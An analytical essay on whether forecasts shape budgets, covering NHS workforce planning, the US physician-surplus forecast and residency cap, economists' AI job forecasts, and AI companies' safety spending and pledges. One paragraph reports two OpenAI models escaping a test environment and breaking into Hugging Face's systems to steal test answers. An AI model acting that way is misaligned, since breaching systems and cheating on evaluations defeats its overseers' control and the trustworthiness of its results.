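The BMA (2024), the doctors' union, says it has "long called for" regular public projections of staffing. In November 2021 the House of Commons voted down an amendment by Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, that would have required the government to publish independently verified projections every two years. In spring 2022 the Commons rejected a similar amendment from the House of Lords. The Health and Care Act 2022 instead requires a report at least every five years on the system for assessing and meeting staffing needs, but the report need not include projections.

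The government did want forecasts for its own use. In January 2022, between the two rejections, it asked NHS England, the body that runs the health service, for a long-term strategy with scenarios for staff supply and demand. Officials had also planned to publish a working paper on the options, *Framework 15*, that July, but it never appeared. The government was reluctant to publish forecasts, plausibly because a published shortage puts pressure on the Treasury to pay for more training. By November 2022 the case for projections had hardly changed in a year, but Hunt, one of their main supporters, had become chancellor and controlled the budget. That month he promised an independently verified plan.

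### The 2023 plan and its model

NHS England published its Long Term Workforce Plan in June 2023. The plan estimated that the service was already short of about 150,000 full-time staff, and that on existing trends and commitments the gap would reach 260,000 to 360,000 by 2036-37. To close the gap, the workforce would grow from 1.4 million to 2.3-2.4 million. Medical school intakes would double by 2031 and nursing intakes would nearly double.

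The government announced £2.4 billion to fund the first extra training places through 2028-29. Over six years that is about £400 million a year, or 9% of the £4.5 billion that the NHS spent on education and training in 2022-23. The government explicitly tied this money to a forecast, so this is a clear case of action. But the commitment ends in March 2029, a few months before a student who began a five-year medical degree in autumn 2024 would graduate.

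It is unclear whether the forecast came before the decision, because the published numbers partly reflect what ministers were prepared to consider. The modellers had mostly finished after a year, but NHS England, the health department and the Treasury kept discussing the policy options until publication. In the last stage, which NHS England called triangulation, analysts adjusted training places and foreign recruitment by hand until supply roughly matched demand. They ran the final version of the model four days before the plan came out.

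The National Audit Office reviewed the model at the request of the Treasury, the health department and NHS England, and reported nine months after the plan. It called the work a significant achievement and could reproduce the results of the central model. It could not fully reproduce the published figures, because nobody had documented the manual adjustments. It also questioned several assumptions:

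- The increase in training places was at the top of the range that NHS England thought possible, and NHS England had not assessed whether universities and hospitals could provide it.
- The NHS would recruit no doctors from abroad from the mid-2030s, which the auditors judged unreasonable.
- The number of fully qualified GPs would rise by only 4% from its 2021 level, while the number of consultants would rise by 49%, so trainees and other doctors would have to take on more of the GPs' work.

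Productivity may matter more than any of these. The model assumed that staff would become 1.5% more productive in each of the first three years, make no gains for two years, then improve by 0.8% a year, for a total of about 13% over fifteen years. If productivity did not improve at all, the NHS would need roughly 300,000 more staff to do the same work, about as many as the whole projected shortfall. The assumption is only slightly optimistic compared with the long-term average for health care, which is 0.7% a year on a broader measure, but productivity was falling before the pandemic. The plan included a single projection of future demand for services and only a narrow range of uncertainty.

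None of this justified waiting, because the service was already short of staff. The auditors noted that short-term funding and a promise to update the plan gave NHS England a chance to correct the number of places later. A plan can work despite a poor forecast for 2036 if planners start early and revise it as evidence arrives.

NHS England has not kept to that schedule. It promised new projections about every two years, so the first were due around mid-2025, although it allowed itself to align them with budgets. PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (December 2026) reported that the successor, a ten-year plan, was "now expected in the new year". Money is also tight. Lister's *Burnham and Healey extinguish NHS funding hopes* (2026), an article for a campaigning website, cites a report in *The Times* that the prime minister and chancellor had told the health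 secretary to expect little relief.

Paying for places does not guarantee that students will fill them, either. The plan aimed to nearly double the intake, but by March 2024 the number of student nurses had fallen twice since it came out, according to the Royal College of Nursing, a union that was campaigning for more investment. That month the Health Foundation, a research charity, was still asking for a law to require independent scrutiny of workforce plans.

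### The American forecast of a surplus

In the 1960s and early 1970s the United States expanded its medical schools and made immigration easier for foreign doctors because it feared a shortage. By 1976 Congress had decided that the country had enough doctors, though too few in some specialties and places. The health secretary set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to work out how many doctors the country would need.

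Itzhak Jacoby, who had directed the federal office that staffed the committee, described its method in *Physician Manpower* (1981). The forecast of supply was fairly mechanical. It followed doctors from medical school through their hospital training (residency) and into practice, then subtracted those who would leave. The forecast of need relied much more on judgement. For each specialty, a panel of experts estimated how many people would have each illness, how many of them would see a doctor and how often, and how many visits a nurse or other professional could handle instead.

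| Year | Forecast supply | Forecast need | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 535,750 | 466,000 | 69,750 |
| 2000 | 642,950 | 498,250 | 144,700 |

A surplus is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can change it a lot. If the country needed 15% more doctors in 2000 than the panels thought, the surplus would fall by half, and if it needed 29% more, there would be none. The committee had evidence that need was hard to measure. It estimated that the country would need about 30,000 surgeons in seven specialties in 1990, but when its consultants applied the rates of surgery in different parts of New England, the estimates ranged from 18,000 to 38,000. The committee also treated a specialty as close to balance if it had between 80% and 120% of the doctors it needed. By that standard, the total supply of doctors for 1990, at 115% of need, would have been close to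 balance.

Green, Dodoo and colleagues (2004) found in *The Physician Workforce of the United States* that the forecast of supply came within 5% of the actual number of doctors in 2000, counted by the committee's own method. But according to California Healthline's *Physician Surplus*, Richard Cooper, a workforce researcher in Wisconsin, pointed out that the surplus of 165,000 doctors that experts had predicted for 2000 had not appeared. Cooper accepted that doctors were abundant but thought the surplus was too small to justify cutting training.

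### How far the forecast caused the cap

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals to train residents. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 capped the number of residents each hospital could claim for at its 1996 level, with exceptions for some new and rural programmes. The American Hospital Association's *Medical Education* attributes the cap to forecasts, saying that Congress "anticipated a surplus of physicians".

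GMENAC's report probably did not directly cause the cap. It appeared seventeen years earlier and recommended that medical schools admit fewer students, while keeping the existing system of paying for residencies. The wish to spend less on medical education also predated the report. According to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy*, the Ford, Carter and Reagan administrations all asked Congress to cut this funding, and Congress did so more slowly than they wanted.

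Later forecasts are more likely to have influenced policy. The Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) reported that most studies over the previous fifteen years had found an oversupply of physicians. The number of residents was growing by about 4% a year, largely because hospitals received federal money for each one and filled the extra posts with graduates of foreign medical schools. The institute recommended that Medicare limit the number of posts it funded, as several other advisory bodies had proposed in 1995. In 1997 Congress enacted roughly what these groups had recommended.

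The case still does not pass the full test of influence, because the budget is a strong alternative explanation for the cap on residents. Davis (2000), in *The Effects of the Balanced Budget Act of 1997*, a paper for the government's advisers on medical training, states that Congress acted partly to control the growth of training posts. But the law's main purpose was to balance the budget by 2002, and Medicare had paid teaching hospitals about $6.8 billion for training in 1997. The law also reduced a separate payment for teaching hospitals' higher running costs. Most likely, the deficit made Congress look for savings, and the forecasts made a cap on residents seem a safe way to save money.

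*Physician workforce planning and boom–bust economic cycles* (2023) looks back at a similar case in Canada. During a recession, governments responded to Morris Barer and Greg Stoddart's report on the supply of doctors with major cuts to medical school places and postgraduate training. They deferred or avoided other reforms, including changes to how doctors were paid, although Barer and Stoddart had warned that complementary measures were also needed. Finance ministries may find a forecast much easier to accept when acting on it saves money than when it requires spending, as it did in England.

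### From surplus to shortage

The Council on Graduate Medical Education (COGME), which advises Congress and the health department, still expected a surplus after the cap took effect. In its fourteenth report, it wanted the number of doctors entering residency to fall from 23,143 in 1997-98 to 20,655 by 2000-01, and proposed further incentives to cut posts if it did not fall that far. In November 2003, the council instead predicted a shortage of about 85,000 doctors by 2020 and recommended raising the annual number of medical graduates by 3,000. If Congress had followed the earlier advice in full, it would have removed about 2,500 new trainees a year shortly before the council asked for more.

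Inside Higher Ed reported that the Association of American Medical Colleges later predicted a shortage of more than 130,000 doctors by 2025, and called for 30% more medical students and more residencies funded by Medicare. These forecasts also subtract one large number from another, and they come from an association whose members would receive much of the money. The American Hospital Association, which wants 15,000 more funded posts, has the same financial interest. Green and colleagues sensibly advised family doctors to "avoid over-reacting to the workforce study of the day".

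The cap may also have done less damage than its critics suggest, because it limited payments but still let hospitals train more people at their own expense. *Loss of Primary Care Residency Positions Amidst Growth in Other Specialties* (Weida, Phillips and colleagues, 2010) reports that the number of trainees grew by 7.8% after 1997. That is far slower than the earlier 4% a year, but COGME had found that growth was already levelling off, partly because hospitals expected cuts. The cap set a single limit for each hospital, so hospitals could choose which specialties to train. Posts in primary care fell, which was the opposite of what the council wanted.

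Whether Congress was right to act on the forecasts depended on how likely a surplus of doctors was and how much worse a shortage would be. Suppose that a missing doctor does twice as much harm as a surplus one. Cutting a training post then prevents 1 unit of harm if there is a surplus and causes 2 if there is a shortage, so the cut is worthwhile only if the probability of a surplus is above two-thirds. The Institute of Medicine preferred too many doctors to too few, which implies a threshold above one half. Almost every expert body was predicting a surplus in 1996, so Congress could reasonably have believed that the probability was high enough.

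The design of the cap is harder to defend than the decision to limit spending. Congress based each hospital's limit on one past year and set no date to review it. It did not fund a substantial number of additional posts until December 2020, when it added 1,000, seventeen years after its advisers had changed their minds. Inertia often stops institutions from acting on a forecast, but it can also keep a policy in place after the forecast behind it has proved wrong.

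### What economists expect AI to do to jobs

Workforce planning for AI starts from an even less certain forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of about eight hours giving overall forecasts for the American economy, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

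| Group | People in sample | Median growth a year, 2045–49 | The same if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% |

(Growth is in gross domestic product, or GDP. Slightly fewer people answered this question.)

The overall growth forecasts are close to the current rate of 2.4%, even though economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, compared with 13% from superforecasters and 18% from the public. Strictly, participants were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would judge the closest match. If progress is rapid, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half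 of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Most of the other half reflects trends, such as an ageing population, that would reduce the share anyway.

These numbers are much less alarming than some from the AI industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. A labour ministry that follows the economists' median would have little reason to reorganise its budget, so its inaction would not be a warning-response gap. The 14% chance of rapid progress is a better reason to prepare than the median, as long as the measures are cheap compared with the loss they would avoid.

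Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than those who did not. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and region made little difference to most results. People who volunteer for eight hours of questions about AI may still differ from their colleagues in ways that weights cannot correct.

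The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. An institution that waits for better AI timelines before planning for job losses may therefore be waiting for the wrong information. Even if everyone agreed on the year AI could do most office work, economists would still disagree about how many office workers would lose their jobs.

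### Retraining and its alternatives

Among the economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a guaranteed job for everyone. The public favoured both the targeted and the broad measures, but in an earlier experiment, telling people that powerful AI would come sooner did not increase their support for retraining.

Many retraining courses take months, while training a doctor can take a decade, so a government can wait to see which jobs are disappearing before it pays for most of the retraining places. But health planners know what a nurse or a surgeon will do, whereas AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), a commentary on policy options, points out that it is unclear which industries workers should retrain for. A course that prepares bookkeepers for another office job could be wasted if AI soon does that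 job too.

Wage insurance avoids this problem by topping up the pay of displaced workers who take a new job for less money. An American wage insurance scheme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by about four months and raised total earnings by more than $18,000 a person, according to a study that Karger and colleagues cite. It also paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefit payments. If an expanded scheme did the same, it would be worth having no matter how unlikely rapid AI progress is. But the workers in the American scheme lost their jobs while other employers were still hiring. A scheme that rewards people for finding new work will help less if AI reduces the number of jobs everywhere at once.

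Some preparation does need to start early. AI Frontiers recommends better labour market data and faster systems for paying benefits, because weaknesses in both slowed relief during Covid-19. It also reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson think governments should start experimenting now with giving citizens a share of capital, since spreading ownership widely would take decades. The commentary describes governments as "not remotely prepared" for the scale of the problem, but it does not audit their budgets.

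A few governments, legislators and employers have responded to the prospect of job losses. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Department of Labor to use existing funds, where appropriate, to retrain workers displaced by AI. It also ordered a research hub to plan for a range of possible effects. Both steps build on what the department already does, and neither depends on a particular forecast. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report job losses caused by AI, and Hawley justified it with the forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment. Using the forecast to argue for the bill meets the first condition of the test of influence, but introducing a bill does not change any budget.

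In a May 2023 interview, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI could replace about 30% of some 26,000 back-office jobs within five years, and that the company would slow or pause hiring for such roles. If IBM did so because of the forecast, the forecast changed a decision, but in a way that hastened the job losses it predicted. In an earlier experiment, managers who watched a video about job displacement also planned to hire fewer people. IBM may have wanted to cut those costs anyway, and an interview is weaker evidence than a staffing plan.

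Evidence on whether AI has already reduced employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

### Training doctors when AI may do some of their work

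Health planners will soon have to account for AI in their workforce plans. A medical student who starts in autumn 2027 will become a consultant between 2039 and 2042. If AI raised the productivity of NHS staff by one extra percentage point a year for the last ten years of the 2023 plan, the service would need about 220,000 fewer people by 2036-37, which would remove most of the projected shortfall. *Fit for the Future* (2025), the Department of Health and Social Care's ten-year plan for the NHS, already projects fewer staff by 2035 than the 2023 plan did, and it relies heavily on new technology.

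This resembles the American forecast of a surplus, because it gives a finance ministry a respectable reason to pay for fewer medical students. Under the same assumption about costs as for the American cap, a government should cut medical school places only if it thinks a surplus is more than two-thirds likely. The LEAP panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and even AGI might not make doctors redundant if patients or regulators insisted on a human doctor. The government could keep its medical school places and, if productivity does rise, first reduce recruitment from abroad, since it can reverse that decision within a year or two.

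## Budgets and safety staffing at AI companies

AI companies can act on a forecast much faster than a health service. OpenAI, for example, reviews its computing budget every quarter and can move researchers between teams at short notice. If a company's leaders accept a short timeline but spend little on safety, they therefore cannot blame long lead times.

### No known budget decision based on a survey

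Nobody seems to have credited an expert survey with a spending or hiring decision at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in any public study, board paper, company filing or staff account. Most board papers are private, so surveys may have had some influence that outsiders cannot see. But the indirect evidence suggests that the surveys had little effect.

The companies' leaders have mostly predicted much earlier dates than the 2047 or 2050 found in the surveys. A company that planned around the survey dates would have had less reason to hurry, so the surveys probably did not cause the rush to build.

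Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, used benchmarks and internal records to show that AI was already speeding up AI development. In September, the company reported that its model Claude had led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude study how each type was carried out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. Anthropic calls the method a prototype, and using its own model to grade its own work may overstate the result. Still, managers are more likely to act on figures about their own staff than on a survey of outside academics.

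In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

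Budgets may also influence survey forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. This is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Forecasters can read about data centres that companies have already announced, so those plans may have shaped the forecast.

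### What the companies said, spent and counted

The table compares leaders' forecasts with figures for spending and safety work.

| Company | What a leader or the company said | Spending or funding | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | Computing costs growing about threefold a year (2026) | About 25 people on one team (May 2024); about 16 working on AGI safety (August 2024) |
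| Anthropic | January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Nearly $10 billion on computing (July to September 2026) | About 6% of research computing power (13–20 July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 2025: AGI in five to ten years (Demis Hassabis) | About $91 billion of capital spending by its parent, Alphabet (2025) | No comparable figure |
| Meta | July 2025: superintelligence "now in sight" (Mark Zuckerberg) | About $72 billion of capital spending (2025) | No comparable figure |
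| xAI | April 2024: AI smarter than any human within about two years (Elon Musk) | Raised $20 billion from investors (January 2026) | No comparable figure |

The spending figures measure different things. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and Anthropic's covers computing and infrastructure. Alphabet's and Meta's figures cover capital spending by the whole group, including data centres that serve search or advertising. The figure for xAI is the money it raised, which may be more or less than it spent.

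The companies with the shortest timelines do not seem to be the biggest spenders. Hassabis gave one of the later dates in the table, yet Alphabet spent the most. Alphabet is profitable enough to invest heavily in AI whatever its leaders think about AGI. Safety figures are available for only two companies, so outsiders cannot check whether companies with shorter timelines do more safety work.

### Why counts of safety work disagree

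The two OpenAI figures count different groups. The 25 people were on one team, Superalignment, when the company closed it. The other figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. His count depended on his own judgement of which colleagues worked on long-term risks. A company could get a much larger number by including security engineers and people who test products for harmful answers.

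Anthropic estimated that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. The estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and the computing power that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). It also doesn't measure staffing, and safety's share of the staff could be higher than 6% because safety research tends to need less computing power than training a large model.

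The two accounts also differ on what a 12% figure measures. 凤凰网 reports it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes reports it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing power, which would not show how much went to safety.

How a company classifies work that serves both safety and capability can change safety's reported share more than measurement error does. Suppose a company uses 6 units of computing power purely for safety, 20 for training that makes a model both more obedient and more useful, and 74 purely for capability. Safety's share is 6% if the company counts only the pure safety work and 26% if it also counts the mixed work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of capability research for use in limits on AI development. The definition errs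 toward including harmless work, because companies could otherwise evade the limit by relabeling their capability projects. Anthropic's cautious count follows a similar principle, but a company that wanted to look safe would have an incentive to count mixed work as safety.

Safety's share of research computing also doesn't show how much is spent. If half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 was for research, safety's 6% would be about $300 million for the quarter. Anthropic spent only $433 million on all its computing in 2023, so its spending on safety research has probably grown greatly, even if the share has fallen. Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on whether AI gets harder to make safe as models grow.

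### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI warned that such systems could arrive within the decade and that it had no way to control them. It promised the team's effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The commitment was unusually clear because it linked a forecast and a stated danger to an amount of a scarce resource.

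In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller amount through its ordinary quarterly budget. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about these refusals. Other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

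The team published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which closed the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

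Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have resented how OpenAI treated the team. But Leike's public account supports what they said, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the team received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

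OpenAI had not defined how to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the third reading, a team that received 1% to 2% in its first year was still on schedule. But OpenAI closed the team before the larger allocation was due.

The phrase "secured to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its supply then tripled every year, roughly as its spending has recently.

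| Date | Total supply | 20 units a year, as a share | 5 units a year, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team less than 1% of its computing power by 2026. A promise of 20% of each year's supply would have prevented this.

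In a 2024 letter, OpenAI stated that it had committed the 20% to AI safety, not specifically to Superalignment. The pledge can be read that way, and the company may have spent a good deal on safety work outside Superalignment. But a broader definition of safety makes the promise easier to keep, and OpenAI seems never to have published a calculation that outsiders could check.

OpenAI stated the danger and promised resources to address it, then gave them to other work. Commercial pressure is the most likely explanation, but the lack of a powerful supporter also mattered. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never returned to work after this, which left the team without anyone senior enough to argue for its budget. Five of the sources thought the shortages had worsened after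 the dispute, though another said they had existed from the start. American city staff also ranked support from above first among the things that would have helped them.

### Later changes to safety teams

Superalignment's remaining members moved to other jobs at OpenAI as the company, according to Goldman (2024), folded the team's work into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended an approach to safety that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Meta had split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

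Closing a safety team does not necessarily reduce safety work, because a researcher who works with product developers may influence a model more than one in a separate department. But it makes the safety budget harder to protect, since no team remains to object when requests are refused. It also makes safety staff harder to count. According to Tech Brew, when *The New Yorker* asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "That’s not, like, a thing." The representative may have been unfamiliar with the term, since OpenAI still employed people to study dangerous behaviour in its models.

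Departures from one company are also a poor measure of safety staffing across the field. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in August 2024, both joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Researchers have since left Anthropic too. Axios reported in early 2026 that one had resigned partly to write poetry, the same week an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns.

OpenAI devoted more computing power to safety after its own models caused harm. In July 2026, it disclosed that two of them had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved. The following month, it said that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its use of computing power and paused some training of its most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring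 adds about 20% compute overhead*), while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

This 20% does not fulfill the 2023 promise, because monitoring today's models is different from research on how to control much more capable ones, and adding 20% to the cost of whatever is monitored makes monitoring only one-sixth of the total. But it was a real cost, accepted within weeks of the incident. Water managers and governments likewise seem to prepare more readily after recent trouble than after a forecast.

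### Whether short timelines sped up investment

Forecasts may have changed budgets at AI companies mainly by leading them to build faster. If so, looking only at safety spending would miss most of the forecasts' influence.

Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, although personal conflicts also played a part. The founders expected AI to become extremely powerful and dangerous, so in 2021 they started a company to build it more carefully. By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic may have improved safety practices across the industry, but it also gave every other developer another strong rival.

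Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public provides more recent evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's central business plan is to have AI develop its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. The filing partly meets the test of influence, because a document written for investors links an expectation about AI's abilities to the company's plans. However, the expectation was the company's own and did not come from a survey.

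Revenue is the main alternative to AGI forecasts as an explanation for why AI companies buy more chips. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026. Its gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year. The price of renting an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December even though much better chips were available. A company with so many customers would buy more chips even if nobody there expected AGI.

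A timeline forecast changes a company's decision to build a data centre only if it moves the expected return above or below the cost. Suppose a data centre costs 40 and will earn 30 from ordinary customers, or 130 if AI can automate research by 2028. The expected return is 30 + 100p, where p is the probability of automation, so the company should build if p is above 10%. A forecast that raises p from 5% to 20% changes the decision from not building to building. If ordinary customers will pay 45 instead, the company should build whatever the forecast, because their payments alone cover the cost.

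Anthropic has moved towards the second case. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, above the nearly $10 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure. Forecasts of powerful AI probably had more influence in the early years, when companies were raising money for products that few people yet paid for.

Changes over time also favour revenue as an explanation for recent spending. Amodei's published timeline was already short in January 2025. In a later interview with Fortune, he mocked his rivals' spending, joking that some were trying to buy enough data centres to "over-leverage" themselves. By October 2026, Anthropic had made computing commitments equal to about twenty years of spending at its current rate. Amodei's timeline had stayed short throughout, but the company's revenue had grown many times over. He may also have become more confident in his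 forecast, particularly after Anthropic's internal measurements showed Claude leading more of the research.

Anthropic could not pay for $800 billion of commitments out of its present sales, so they depend on a forecast. The forecast could simply be that demand will keep growing. Wiblin estimates that the largest technology companies would spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and would need roughly that much revenue a year to earn a good return. He thinks the industry could reach that revenue without superintelligence if current trends continued for another couple of years. Investors with very different beliefs about AGI can therefore support the same data centre.

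Competition adds to the pressure from both causes. A company can lose customers as soon as a rival releases a successful model, but it loses none when a survey is published. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's third quarter as difficult, partly because an OpenAI model had impressed users. If managers respond to a rival's release by buying more chips, they may appear to be reacting to a shorter timeline, especially since the same release will probably lead forecasters to predict earlier dates.

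Forecasts of short AI timelines have probably sped up investment, but the size of the effect is unknown. The best evidence would be budgets that companies wrote before their revenue grew quickly, with explanations of what they would have bought if AI had progressed more slowly.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for a way to slow down AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, and the number kept growing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that signers wanted the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, including technical tools and rules. They were most concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can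 understand or control.

Some of the signers set company strategy. Notebookcheck lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Meta's chief scientist. Two non-profit organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement. The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later.

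OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI replied that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That week, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

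The statement is strong evidence that people inside the companies accept the warning, but signing it did not change a budget. The incident at Hugging Face had become public shortly before, so they may have signed because of that rather than because of a timeline. Their request, like Amodei's later call for a slower pace, is consistent both with companies being trapped in a race and with companies only wanting to look responsible.

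Since then Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, the company published its figures on automation, monitoring and the use of computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and that it expects the figures to shift if the industry coordinates. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, which would make it useful for enforcing a slowdown. Publishing the data is a small sacrifice for Anthropic compared with slowing down, but if the other companies did the same, each could check whether its rivals were keeping to an agreement.

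### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges; in February, it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

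The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that supporters also included Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings but disagree about what it should do instead. Some signers run their own AI companies and may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers.

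Anthropic has publicly defended its strategy in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. On this view, spending heavily on capability is part of the safety plan, because a company that falls behind cannot set an example that others need to follow. The argument is coherent but hard to test, because it would justify almost any level of such spending unless Anthropic said in advance what evidence would show that the strategy was failing.

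The critics in effect accuse Anthropic of using its warnings symbolically. The filing for its share sale partly supports that accusation and partly counts against it. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", even though this could deter them from buying shares. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

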